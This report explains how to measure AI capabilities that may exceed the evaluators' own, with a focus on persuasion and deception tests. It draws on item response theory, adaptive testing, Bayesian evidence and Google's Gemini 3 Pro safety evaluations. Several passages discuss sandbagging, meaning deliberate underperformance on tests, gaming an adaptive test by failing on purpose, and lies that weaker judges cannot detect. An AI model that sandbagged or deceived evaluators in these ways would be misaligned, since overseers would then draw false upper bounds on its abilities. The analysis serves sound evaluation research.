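# What Tests by Weaker Evaluators Show About AI Systems of Unknown Ability

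## Testing a system whose ability is unknown

Capability evaluations set tasks for an AI system to find out what it can do. Developers run them before releasing a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them too. School examinations and intelligence tests work in much the same way, but the people who write them usually know roughly how able the candidates are, while evaluators of a new AI system may not. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed a test meant to suit any agent, and the first difficulty it listed was that evaluation gets harder the less one knows about the examinee. Evaluation is harder still when the examinee may be better at the task than the examiners. Persuasion and deception are especially hard to test because the difficulty of the task depends on who is being persuaded or deceived.

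A company about to release a chatbot might test how persuasive it is by asking several hundred volunteers for their opinions on a policy, telling them to resist changing their minds, and having the chatbot argue the other side for ten minutes. Suppose most of the volunteers keep their opinions. The chatbot may be a poor persuader, or it may be a good one that nobody prompted well, that had too little time, or that faced stubborn people on a topic where opinions rarely change. If it is far more persuasive than anyone who designed the test, the designers may not have known what to ask of it.

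Google ran a study of roughly this kind, described in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It recruited 610 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Of these, 421 chatted with a model that was instructed to persuade them of a given position and had a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. Google compared people's opinions before and after, and recorded whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not detectably more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results were not close to the alarm level Google had set. Google concluded that the model had not reached its "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. It concluded the same for its other risk areas and therefore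 judged the model acceptable to deploy.

### Who is testing whom, and for what

The *tested system* is the AI system whose ability is in question, here Gemini 3 Pro. The *evaluator* is whoever designs, runs and interprets the test, here Google. The *target* is the person or model that the tested system tries to persuade or deceive, and the *judge* is whoever scores a single performance. One party can fill two of these roles. Google's volunteers were both targets and judges, because their own ratings supplied the score. In a companion test, the target was a second chatbot playing an undecided user. Usage in the field varies. For example, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses "evaluator" for the person or model that scores outputs, which this report calls the judge.

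*Success* means that the tested system did what the task required, and *failure* means that it did not. Neither term implies that the system is safe or unsafe. People use "passing" to mean either completing the task or being judged safe. For example, a chatbot that changes nobody's mind has failed at persuasion, but its developer may say that it passed the safety test. In Google's cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, and that result was grounds for an alert.

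An evaluator's choice of what counts as success can change the result of a test. Evaluators who count changed opinions, for example, could rank the same AI systems differently from those who count petition signatures. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few data points, the researchers could have missed a modest correlation. Still, supplying facts about the issue was among the best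 strategies for shifting opinion and the worst of the eight for producing signatures.

*Ability* is what a system can do when it tries and is prompted well. *Tendency* is what it is inclined to do. Researchers usually call these "capability" and "propensity", and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate will probably do badly on persuasion tasks. Its low score then reflects its inclinations, and someone could still draw out the skill.

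Another difference between ability and a tendency is that more ability never hurts, while too much or too little of a tendency can cause failure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious system takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Only a system in between picks the best option, the even chance of $30, although the arithmetic is easy for all of them.

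Google measured how often its models used manipulative cues separately from how effectively they manipulated people. Gemini 3 Pro used these cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, even when nobody had asked it to persuade, but Google saw no evidence that it manipulated people more effectively.

Evaluators want to establish a *lower bound*, a level that the system's ability has been shown to reach, and an *upper bound*, a level that it has been shown not to exceed. A success supplies a lower bound fairly directly. For example, a system that solved 11 hard hacking challenges can solve challenges of that sort. A company deciding whether to release a system mostly wants the upper bound, which evaluators can infer only from failures. But low tendency, poor prompting or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) could produce the same failures as weak ability.

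### Where the difficulty comes from

The *difficulty* of a task is the ability at which a system has an even chance of success. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) sorts tests of behaviour into collections of problems, matches against other players, and assessment by or against humans. These categories also differ in what makes a test hard, and so in how much control the evaluator has over difficulty. Raising the difficulty "at will" would mean choosing any level, setting the test to it, and knowing that the setting is correct.

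An evaluator can make an arithmetic test harder by using longer numbers, even without being good at multiplication. If a system multiplies three-digit numbers without error, the evaluator can give it thirty-digit or three-hundred-digit numbers and still check the answers with a simple program.

Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of Google's 12 hard hacking challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which left little room to measure stronger systems. Google had expected this and had already built a harder set of 13 challenges with an outside partner. In these, the system must carry out a whole attack, starting with reconnaissance, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Building the set took expertise and time, but the builders knew what would make an attack harder, and they could tell whether the system had succeeded by checking whether it had captured a "flag", the agreed proof of a break-in.

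In chess, the difficulty of the test depends on the opponent. The rules and the opening position are the same for everyone, but beating the world champion is much harder than beating a novice. Hernández-Orallo notes that a match's result is relative to the other participants; the Elo system turns these relative results into ratings. An evaluator who wants a harder test has to find a stronger player, and once a program beats every human, that player has to be another program. Handicaps let weaker players remain useful opponents for somewhat longer. For example, the program can start without its queen, but then someone has to work out how much of a disadvantage the missing queen is against that opponent.

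How hard it is to persuade or deceive someone depends on the person. An argument that persuades one person may not persuade another, and a lie that fools a stranger won't fool someone who saw what happened. An evaluator can make the task harder by recruiting sceptical volunteers, choosing topics on which people hold firm views, or having the system ask for a month's wages instead of a signature, but nobody knows in advance how much harder each change makes it. Ethics committees will block some of these changes. The evaluator also can't test the system on anyone more resistant than the most resistant person they can recruit, whereas multiplication problems can always be made longer.

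A 2014 contest at the Royal Society shows how much a score can depend on the humans in the test. In five-minute typed conversations, a chatbot called Eugene convinced 33% of 30 judges that it was human. One of the organisers declared that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time. Hernández-Orallo objected that the result was not significantly different from those of earlier contests, or even from what the program ELIZA had achieved some fifty years before. The judges were also the targets of the deception, so the same chatbot would presumably have scored differently with other people, or with an hour instead of five minutes.

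### The problem in two steps

The right difficulty for a test depends on the very ability that the evaluator wants to measure. A strong system will solve all the easy problems and a weak one will fail all the hard ones, and in both cases the evaluator could have guessed the result beforehand. (Testing theory has a formal measure of this, called test information.)

Hernández Orallo and Dowe found an extreme case of this problem in the definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It defines intelligence as performance across a vast range of possible environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Hernández Orallo and Dowe calculated that 256 very simple environments carry 99.6% of the weight, so almost the whole score comes from trivial tasks. Giving harder environments more weight would help, but nobody can say how much more without information about the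 system being tested. They therefore proposed an adaptive test, which gets harder after a success and easier after a failure. This is enough for arithmetic, where the evaluator can add digits until the system starts to make mistakes.

An adaptive test, however, requires the evaluator to supply harder tasks and recognise what happened on them, and an evaluator weaker than the tested system may be unable to do one or the other. The evaluator cannot supply a harder task when no more resistant target is available. Even when one is available, the evaluator may fail to notice that a task was too easy, or be unable to tell which of two attempts was cleverer. Persuasion is easier to measure than deception, since anyone can count signatures, including people who could never have collected them. A successful lie leaves the judge with the same impression as an honest answer, so the system's best lies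 are the most likely to go undetected.

### Why it matters in late 2026

These problems matter because in some fields AI systems are no longer plainly less able than the people testing them. Persuasion in short text conversations is one such field. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations in which AI systems or humans tried to change people's minds or win donations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. In the paper's first two studies, none of the 318 estimates of an individual human persuader's effect exceeded the AI average.

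That does not settle how persuasive these systems are in general, which Linch, a writer for the research group Forethought, calls "surprisingly difficult to know". In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch guesses that AI persuasion, broadly understood, lies somewhere between the median human and the median professional. The same essay reports that GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile when contractors rated its written arguments against those of users of a Reddit debating forum, and at the 98th when researchers in Zurich covertly deployed it on the forum itself. The two tests differed in more than one respect, and the accounts on the forum invented personal histories, including that of a rape victim, which few laboratories would permit. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI wins in the experiments but finds no evidence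 of such persuasion outside them.

Meanwhile, decisions about release are going ahead. Carro and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act builds benchmarks into several of its key provisions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. OpenAI, by contrast, leaves persuasion risks out of its main safety framework and handles them through usage rules and investigations of misuse, according to its April 2025 announcement *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

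Google ties release to test results most explicitly. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) classes a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels as an acceptable risk for deployment, on the ground that it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. Google builds in some caution by setting its alerts below the critical levels, and in the Gemini 3 Pro report it committed to applying safeguards whenever it could not rule out that a model had reached one. It also describes research on severe manipulation risk as "nascent". But the rule relies on the inference that a system lacks an ability because the evaluator did not find it, which is sound only if the test would have found the ability had it been there.

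## Matching a test's difficulty to an unknown ability

Examiners have a mathematical tool for deciding how hard a test should be, known as item response theory. An item is a single question or task. The theory places test-takers and items on one scale, so that an evaluator can subtract an item's difficulty from a system's ability. In the simplest version, the probability P that the system succeeds depends only on that difference:

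P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If ability and difficulty are equal, P is one half. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. A system two units above an item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and a system six units above it fails about once in 400 attempts. The scale's zero point is arbitrary because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty.

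### What one item reveals

An item helps to locate a system's ability if a small change in ability would noticeably change the chance of success. The slope of the curve measures that change, and for this formula it is P(1−P). Chance makes a result less informative, because a single attempt can go either way, and the variance of a single attempt is also P(1−P). Statisticians define an item's *information* as the square of the slope divided by the variance, which is P(1−P) here. The standard error, roughly the typical mistake in the estimated ability, is one over the square root of the total information from all the items.

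| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Information per item | Standard error with 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 2 |

An item six units too easy gives about a hundredth as much information about ability as a matched one, so an evaluator would need some 10,000 of them to learn as much as from 100 matched items. The formula is symmetrical, so items six units too hard are equally uninformative.

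Real items differ in the steepness of their curves, known as discrimination, as well as in difficulty. An item twice as steep as an ordinary one gives four times as much information when its difficulty matches the system's ability, but only about a thirteenth as much when the two are four units apart. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea to whole benchmarks and plots how precisely each one measures different levels of ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits a curve of this kind to each benchmark it follows. It expects benchmarks with steep curves to saturate quickly, meaning that the best systems soon all score near the top and their scores no longer separate them.

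Guessing makes items that are too hard less informative than items that are too easy by the same amount. If a system can get a four-option question right a quarter of the time by luck, guessing removes about a quarter of the information from items four units too easy. It removes about 95% from items four units too hard, because nearly all the right answers there are lucky. Persuasion tests have a similar problem, since some people change their answers or sign a petition whoever talks to them. If 5% do so, the evaluator loses three-quarters of the information from people who are four units too hard to persuade. Testing a weak persuader on stubborn people therefore takes many more people than the simple formula suggests.

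### When the system succeeds on everything

The standard error of 2 for a gap of six units is optimistic. A system that far above all 100 items has a 78% chance of getting every one of them right, and the usual method of estimation can't handle a perfect score. This method, maximum likelihood, picks the ability that makes the observed results most probable. For example, it places a system that gets 90 of 100 equally difficult items right 2.2 units above them. If the system makes no mistakes, a higher ability always makes the result slightly more probable, so the estimate is infinite.

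A Bayesian evaluator starts with a range of beliefs about the ability, the *prior*, and revises them after seeing the results. This gives a finite answer, but its upper end still comes from the prior. If the test has 100 items of difficulty 0, a system of ability 2 would get them all right about three times in a million, so a perfect score practically rules that ability out. A system would get a perfect score 97% of the time at ability 8 and 99.9% of the time at ability 12. An evaluator who thought those two abilities equally likely before the test would therefore have almost no reason to change that belief after seeing a perfect score.

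The evaluator's best single guess also depends on the prior. If the prior is a bell curve centred on 0, the most probable ability after the perfect score is 3.4 when the prior's standard deviation is 1 and 5.2 when it is 3. Either number would look like a measurement in a table of results, although the difference between them comes entirely from what the evaluator believed before the test.

A test in this situation has reached its *ceiling*, the level above which it gives every system nearly the same score. A score of zero causes the same problem at the low end. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the ceiling on one set of Google's hacking tests and scored zero on another. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, which would put it about 2.4 units above them if they were equally difficult, with a standard error of about 1. One more success would have made the estimate infinite. It solved none of the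 13 harder challenges, so the estimate is infinitely far below them. Google can still get an upper bound from those failures, provided that the model was trying and was well prompted. If those 13 were also equally difficult to one another, a system 1.35 units below them would fail them all only about 5% of the time, so Gemini 3 Pro is probably further below than that.

### Choosing the next item from the last answer

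An evaluator who has no idea of a system's ability can use items with a wide range of difficulties. A hundred items with difficulties spaced evenly over 20 units give a standard error of about 0.45 for any system whose ability is well inside that range, compared with 0.2 if all the items match the system's ability. Computerised adaptive testing recovers most of the lost precision by choosing each item based on the answers so far.

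Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, applied it to language models. Their method, ATLAS, uses a version of the formula that allows for discrimination and guessing, and it works as follows:

1. Start with an estimated ability of 0, the middle of the scale, and give the model the item whose difficulty is closest to that.
2. Update the estimate. In the simplest model, with a standard bell-shaped prior, one right answer to an item of difficulty 0 moves the estimate from 0 to about 0.4.
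3. Calculate how much information each unused item would give at the new estimate, and pick one at random from the best five. The random choice keeps the test from relying too heavily on one type of item.
4. Repeat the updating and choosing until the standard error falls below a set threshold, with at least 30 items and at most 500.

HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks how a described situation continues, has 5,600 items. ATLAS needed 41 of them on average to estimate a model's ability with a mean error of 0.157, on a scale where the models ran from about −3 to 3. A hundred items chosen at random gave an error of 0.240. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, 48 items gave an error of 0.064. Overall, Li and colleagues report that ATLAS could do without up to 90% of the items.

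They also found that two models with the same score can get different estimates. Two models each answered 83.3% of the items on a commonsense benchmark correctly, but one received an ability of 1.2 and the other 0.6, because the first did better on the harder, more discriminating items. (In the simplest version of the theory, equal scores on the same items always give equal estimates.)

However, the error figures measure only the distance from the estimate that the whole bank of items would have given, not whether the bank was hard enough. If all 5,600 items are far too easy for a system, the adaptive test will quickly move to the hardest ones, the system will get those right too, and the evaluator will have only a perfect score and a prior from which to estimate the system's ability.

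The other weakness is that Li and colleagues calculated the difficulties from the answers of existing models, more than 3,000 of them on a public leaderboard. To see how well the difficulties carry over to newer models, they set the difficulties for a science benchmark using 2,998 models released before May 2024, then tested 322 later ones. The mean error rose from 0.084 to 0.126 at the strictest threshold. That is tolerable, but the later models were not as far beyond the earlier ones as a much stronger system would be.

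Few evaluators have thousands of models to work with. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that how precisely an item's difficulty can be estimated depends mainly on how many different models have attempted it. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but does not add another test-taker. They also define "ability" narrowly, as performance on a particular benchmark run in a particular way.

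If every model fails an item, the item's estimated difficulty is infinite, just as the estimated ability of a model that solves every item is infinite. Rare successes let an evaluator extend the scale a little, since a system solves about 2% of items four units above its ability. Beyond that, an evaluator cannot tell from existing systems' answers whether an unsolved item is slightly out of reach, vastly out of reach or impossible. Testing a much stronger system would require exactly those items.

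### Difficulty calculated from theory

Hernández Orallo and Dowe tried to avoid this dependence on earlier test-takers by calculating an item's difficulty from the item itself. They started from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A short program can produce a thousand alternating ones and zeros, but a typical random string needs a program about as long as itself. No algorithm can compute this length for every object, so they used a computable variant that adds the logarithm of the program's longest response time to the program's length.

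Their items are small artificial worlds, or environments, generated by programs. At each step the test-taker sees something, acts, and receives a reward between −1 and 1. They required that random behaviour earn an average reward of zero and that the test-taker's actions never stop affecting the rewards.

ATLAS starts in the middle of its scale, but Hernández Orallo and Dowe wanted to assume nothing about the test-taker, which might be an animal, a brilliant person or a very dull program. Their test therefore begins at a complexity of 1 and allows one microsecond in the first environment. After each environment, the complexity changes in proportion to the average reward. A reward of 1 raises it by 50%, and a reward of −0.5 lowers it by 25%. A test-taker that always earned the full reward would face a complexity of nearly 1,000 after 17 environments. The time allowed grows by half after each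 environment regardless of the reward, so slow test-takers get a full second after about 34 environments. The final score is the average reward over all the environments. The test is called "anytime" because the evaluator can stop at any point and get a rough score, or continue to get a better one.

The proportional rule makes the score harder to game. If any failure lowered the complexity by a fixed step, a test-taker could earn nearly 1 on an easy environment, narrowly fail the next one, drop back to the easy level and average about 0.5. Under the proportional rule, the test-taker needs a reward of −0.67 to undo the rise in complexity that follows a reward of 1, so the average for such a cycle is only 0.17. This removes the benefit of failing on purpose to raise the average, but it does not prevent a system from deliberately scoring low.

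Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns from rewards how good each action is in each situation. The test used seven environments, each with three to nine cells. Two computer-controlled agents moved around the cells in repeating patterns, one leaving positive rewards and the other negative ones. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, with no significant difference. The team did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that the test was probably not general enough.

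Rewards fell as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.26 for the people and −0.44 for the algorithm, so the calculated complexity was related to difficulty. The test still could not tell university staff from a simple learning algorithm. The team had tuned the algorithm for this kind of environment, and the people could not reuse much of what they learned from one exercise to the next. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012), a later paper on the same prototype, adds that the computer-controlled agents did not react to the test-taker and that the prototype did not adapt its complexity. The pilot therefore tested the choice of environments and the measure of complexity, but not the adaptive procedure.

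A deeper problem is that a complicated environment can be easy. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues explain that a short program guarantees a simple environment, but a long one doesn't guarantee a difficult environment, because the test-taker may never run into the complicated parts. A game with simple rules can also be difficult. Hernández Orallo and Dowe acknowledge that the rules of Go are very simple, though the game is hard to play well.

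The theory had worked better for an earlier test made of letter sequences. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) gives the example of a, d, g, j, which has a difficulty of 9 and continues with m. Another sequence, a, a, z, c, y, e, x, has a difficulty of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between a series going forwards and one going backwards. People succeeded less often as the calculated difficulty rose, and their success rates also correlated with their IQ scores. Solving one of these items means finding the program that generates the sequence, so the item and its solution have the same complexity. In an interactive environment the two complexities can differ, and Hernández-Orallo argues that difficulty should then depend on the complexity of the simplest acceptable solution.

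A human being is a very complicated environment, but a simple appeal may be enough to persuade someone to sign something. If the difficulty of persuading them depends on the simplest appeal that would work, an evaluator has to know what would work before calculating that difficulty. A weaker persuader may not know, and will then overestimate how hard the person is to persuade.

### Scales meant to outlast single benchmarks

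More recently, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues also judged difficulty from the item itself, but used written descriptions instead of mathematics. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), they wrote 18 rubrics for what an item demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field. Each rubric has levels from 0 to 5+ with worked examples. A language model then applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, and the team compared its ratings with people's.

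An AI system gets a profile on the same scales, based on the demand levels at which it starts to fail. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would predict failure because the item demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. They tested 15 language models and found that the demand levels predicted success on individual items, including items from new benchmarks, better than methods that did not use the rubrics. An average score is much less useful for this, since nobody can work out from DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a mathematics competition which problems it will get wrong.

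The levels come from descriptions, so they do not change when stronger systems arrive. The rubrics also separate real demands from other things that make items hard. For example, if an item contains ten simple additions and all ten answers must be right, a system with a 95% chance on each would pass only about 60% of the time, although the item requires no better arithmetic than a single addition does. A benchmark can therefore look much harder than its predecessor without measuring a higher level of ability.

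Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as non-saturating, since the numbers have no upper limit. This is true, but the top category of each rubric, 5+, covers everything from level 5 upwards, so somebody still has to write items at levels 6, 7 and 8 and tell them apart. The rubrics were also written for people to understand and for current language models to apply. We don't know whether either could recognise what a task demands when the task is well beyond them.

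The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the opposite approach and relies entirely on results. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so a single one cannot track progress for long. The index combines many of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which uses a model similar to item response theory but with whole benchmarks in place of items. If some systems have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, and every system that has taken either can be placed on the same scale. By mid-2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

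Two benchmarks can give very different results for systems of similar ability. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with an index score of 142, got 78% on a set of mock competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. GPT-5 nano, with an index score three points lower, got 8% on FrontierMath. For much stronger systems, the competition problems reveal little about differences in ability, and FrontierMath is more useful.

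*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reports a record score of 174 on Epoch's index for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 169 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had given GPT-6 Astra 166. Its score probably rose because Epoch recalculates the index as results come in, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Lee also calculated separate scores by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 despite a lower overall score. A single overall score can therefore rank two systems in the wrong order for the ability an evaluator cares about.

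Leading the index also does not show that a system can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead the index.

### High scores and consistent performance

Item response theory treats success as a probability, but most benchmarks give a system one attempt at each item. A high score therefore may not show whether the system performs consistently. Suppose two systems each answer 97% of a set of easy questions correctly. One might fail any of them on a given attempt, while the other always answers the same 97% correctly and always fails the rest.

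An evaluator who asks each question once cannot tell the two systems apart, but they differ when a system has to be right every time. With an independent 97% chance on each attempt, the first system would answer correctly five times in a row on about 86% of the questions, while the second would still do so on 97%.

Slips can also make the estimate of a very able system's ability much too low. In the simple formula, a system that fails 3% of easy items is 3.5 units above them. If those failures are slips unrelated to difficulty, the system may really be ten units above them, and adding more easy items will only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong estimate.

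How much consistency matters depends on the task. A fraudster using an AI system to write to thousands of strangers needs only a few of them to believe the messages, while a system trying to deceive an auditor for a year may fail if it makes one serious mistake. An average success rate that would make a system dangerous when used for mass fraud might therefore leave it harmless against the auditor.

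### Whether persuasion and deception have harder items

All these methods need items above the system's level, and somebody has to know how difficult those items are. In some fields, an evaluator can create such items without being able to solve them. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers and ask a system to recover them from the product. The evaluator knows that an answer exists and can check the system's response immediately, however hard the primes are to find.

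An item in a persuasion test might consist of a person, a topic, a request and a time limit. To calibrate the item's difficulty, the evaluator would have several persuaders of different abilities attempt it. But hearing one good argument changes the volunteer, so the next persuader faces a different item, which doesn't happen with a mathematics problem. Evaluators can get around this by recruiting many similar people and treating the group as the item. The measured difficulty then describes an average member of that group on that topic, and may not hold for anyone else.

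This works for requests that known persuaders sometimes win, but the number of conversations needed grows quickly as the requests get harder. If the best known persuader wins a request from one person in a thousand, the evaluator needs about 5,000 conversations to see five successes. For requests that nobody has ever won, the estimated difficulty is infinite, just as it is for an item that every model fails. There may also be no argument that would win them, and an evaluator can't guarantee that one exists in the way they can guarantee that a factoring problem has a solution.

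An evaluator could build an artificial target, such as a chatbot programmed to give in only when it receives a particular combination of arguments. This would supply test items of any difficulty, with known solutions. But the test would measure how well a system searches for a hidden combination, and there is little reason to think this skill limits its success at persuading people.

Persuasion also may not belong on one scale. The simple formula assumes that a system with more ability does better on every item. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, the versions of the AI that shifted opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. If a bank mixed items about opinions with items about signatures, a system's rank could depend on how many of each it contained. Separate scales would avoid that, but each would need its own supply of difficult items.

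The demand scales partly cover persuasion. One of Zhou and colleagues' 18 rubrics is for "mind modelling and social cognition". Their example, which they suggest may be at level 4, is the Sally-Anne test. One character moves another's marble while its owner is away, and the test-taker has to say where the owner will look for it. Questions like this have right answers, so evaluators can write harder ones with more characters and more layers of belief. These questions measure how well a system works out what people think, which a persuader presumably needs to do. Changing what people think is a further skill, and tests of it have no right answers to mark against.

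Deception tests give the evaluator more control over difficulty, because the evaluator can decide what the target knows. A target who has read half of a document is harder to mislead about it than one who has read none, and a target who remembers every word is nearly impossible to mislead about what it says. The evaluator can therefore make the task harder even for a system that lies better than the evaluator does. The evaluator also knows the truth, and can count the target's false beliefs afterwards. The difficulty at each level of knowledge still depends on how well the target uses the evidence, so the evaluator needs results from other deceivers of known ability to calibrate it.

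## How much a success or a failure proves

Evaluators can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a test result should change their beliefs about a system. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. If an evaluator thinks a system is three times as likely to be a weak persuader as a strong one, the odds of "strong" against "weak" are 1 to 3. After a result, the evaluator multiplies those odds by one number:

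new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability if the system is strong, divided by its probability if the system is weak. If a strong persuader would get a signature 60% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, a signature has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds that the system is strong from 1:3 to 1:1. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. An impressive result is therefore strong evidence of ability only if a weaker system would probably not have produced it.

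### One task and three hypotheses

Suppose an evaluator asks a new system to persuade a volunteer to sign a petition. The evaluator thinks the system is equally likely to be below human level, as good as an expert, or far above any human, and expects such systems to succeed 5%, 40% and 95% of the time, respectively. After seeing the result, the evaluator multiplies each belief by the probability of that result, then rescales the beliefs so that they add up to 100%. After a success, the belief that the system is far above any human is 95 / (5 + 40 + 95), or 68%.

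| Level of the system | Chance of success | Belief before | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below human | 5% | 33% | 4% | 59% |
| Expert | 40% | 33% | 29% | 38% |
| Far above human | 95% | 33% | 68% | 3% |

A single conversation nearly rules out one of the extremes, but hardly changes the evaluator's confidence that the system is at expert level. If ten similar volunteers had the conversation and four signed, the evaluator could be more than 99% sure that the system was at expert level, assuming that one of the three hypotheses was right.

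Whether a success or a failure is stronger evidence depends on which levels the evaluator is comparing. Between "far above human" and "below human", they are equally strong, since a success multiplies the odds of the higher level by 19 and a failure divides them by 19. Between "expert" and "below human", a success multiplies the odds by 8, but a failure divides them by only 1.6. Between "far above human" and "expert", a success multiplies the odds by only 2.4, but a failure divides them by 12. So a signature is good evidence that the system is better than a weak persuader, but not that it is better than an expert.

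The evaluator also has to estimate the success rates. The 95% is a guess, because nobody has a persuader far above human level to measure. If many people refuse to sign anything, even such a system might succeed only 60% of the time. One failure would then leave a 21% chance that the tested system was far above human level, instead of 3%.

Suppose the task is much easier, such as getting volunteers to agree that hospitals should be clean, and the three kinds of system would succeed 96%, 99% and 99.9% of the time. After one success, the evaluator's probabilities for the three kinds are 33%, 34% and 34%, almost exactly what they were before. A hundred successes in a row would change them to 1%, 28% and 70%, which is about as much as the evaluator learned from one signature on the petition. Even this requires the evaluator to know that the rates are 99% and 99.9%. If the few refusals came from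 people who misread the question, all three systems would have the same success rate and no number of successes would distinguish them.

A failure on the easy task would raise the evaluator's belief in "below human" to 78%, but the evaluator would see one less than 2% of the time. As LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains, a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must be balanced by a large chance of weak evidence in the other, because the evaluator's belief after the test, averaged over the possible results, must equal the belief before it.

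If a success would raise the evaluator's belief in an ability, a failure must lower it, at least slightly. An essay on the site Read the Sequences illustrates the mistake of ignoring this with the witch trials that the confessor Friedrich Spee observed. The accusers took an accused woman's fleeing as proof of guilt, and also her staying, on the grounds that the devil must have detained her. An evaluator who treats every success as a sign of great ability and blames every failure entirely on bad prompting would be making a similar mistake.

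### Whether successes prove more than failures

Many writers on AI evaluation hold that successes are strong evidence and failures are weak evidence. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, write that completing a task "conclusively establishes" that the system has the capability. CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of an AI safety textbook, likewise describes a fundamental asymmetry between proving that a system has a capability and proving that it lacks one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it common knowledge that tests give only a lower bound on capability.

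The usual explanation is poor *elicitation*, meaning that the evaluator's prompts, tools or extra training did not bring out what the system can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, found in 2024 that differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did on certain tasks where models act as agents.

Poor elicitation weakens the evidence from a failure without necessarily weakening the evidence from a success. Suppose a capable system, properly prompted, would solve a hacking challenge 80% of the time, and an incapable one 10% of the time. A success then multiplies the odds that the system is capable by 8, and a failure divides them by 4.5. Now suppose that only a quarter of the evaluator's prompts work and the rest always lead to failure. The success rates fall to 20% and 2.5%. A success still multiplies the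 odds by 8, but a failure now divides them by only about 1.2.

Successes can be rare for other reasons too. If a capable system wins a large donation from one person in a hundred and an incapable one from one in ten thousand, a single donation multiplies the odds that the system is capable by 100, while a single refusal lowers them by about 1%. The common claim is right in cases like these.

When a capable system is more likely to succeed than an incapable one, a success on a single attempt is stronger evidence than a failure if the two systems' success rates add up to less than 100%, and weaker evidence if they add up to more. The common claim that a success proves more than a failure is therefore wrong when the evaluator expects any capable system to succeed and would not be very surprised if an incapable one did too.

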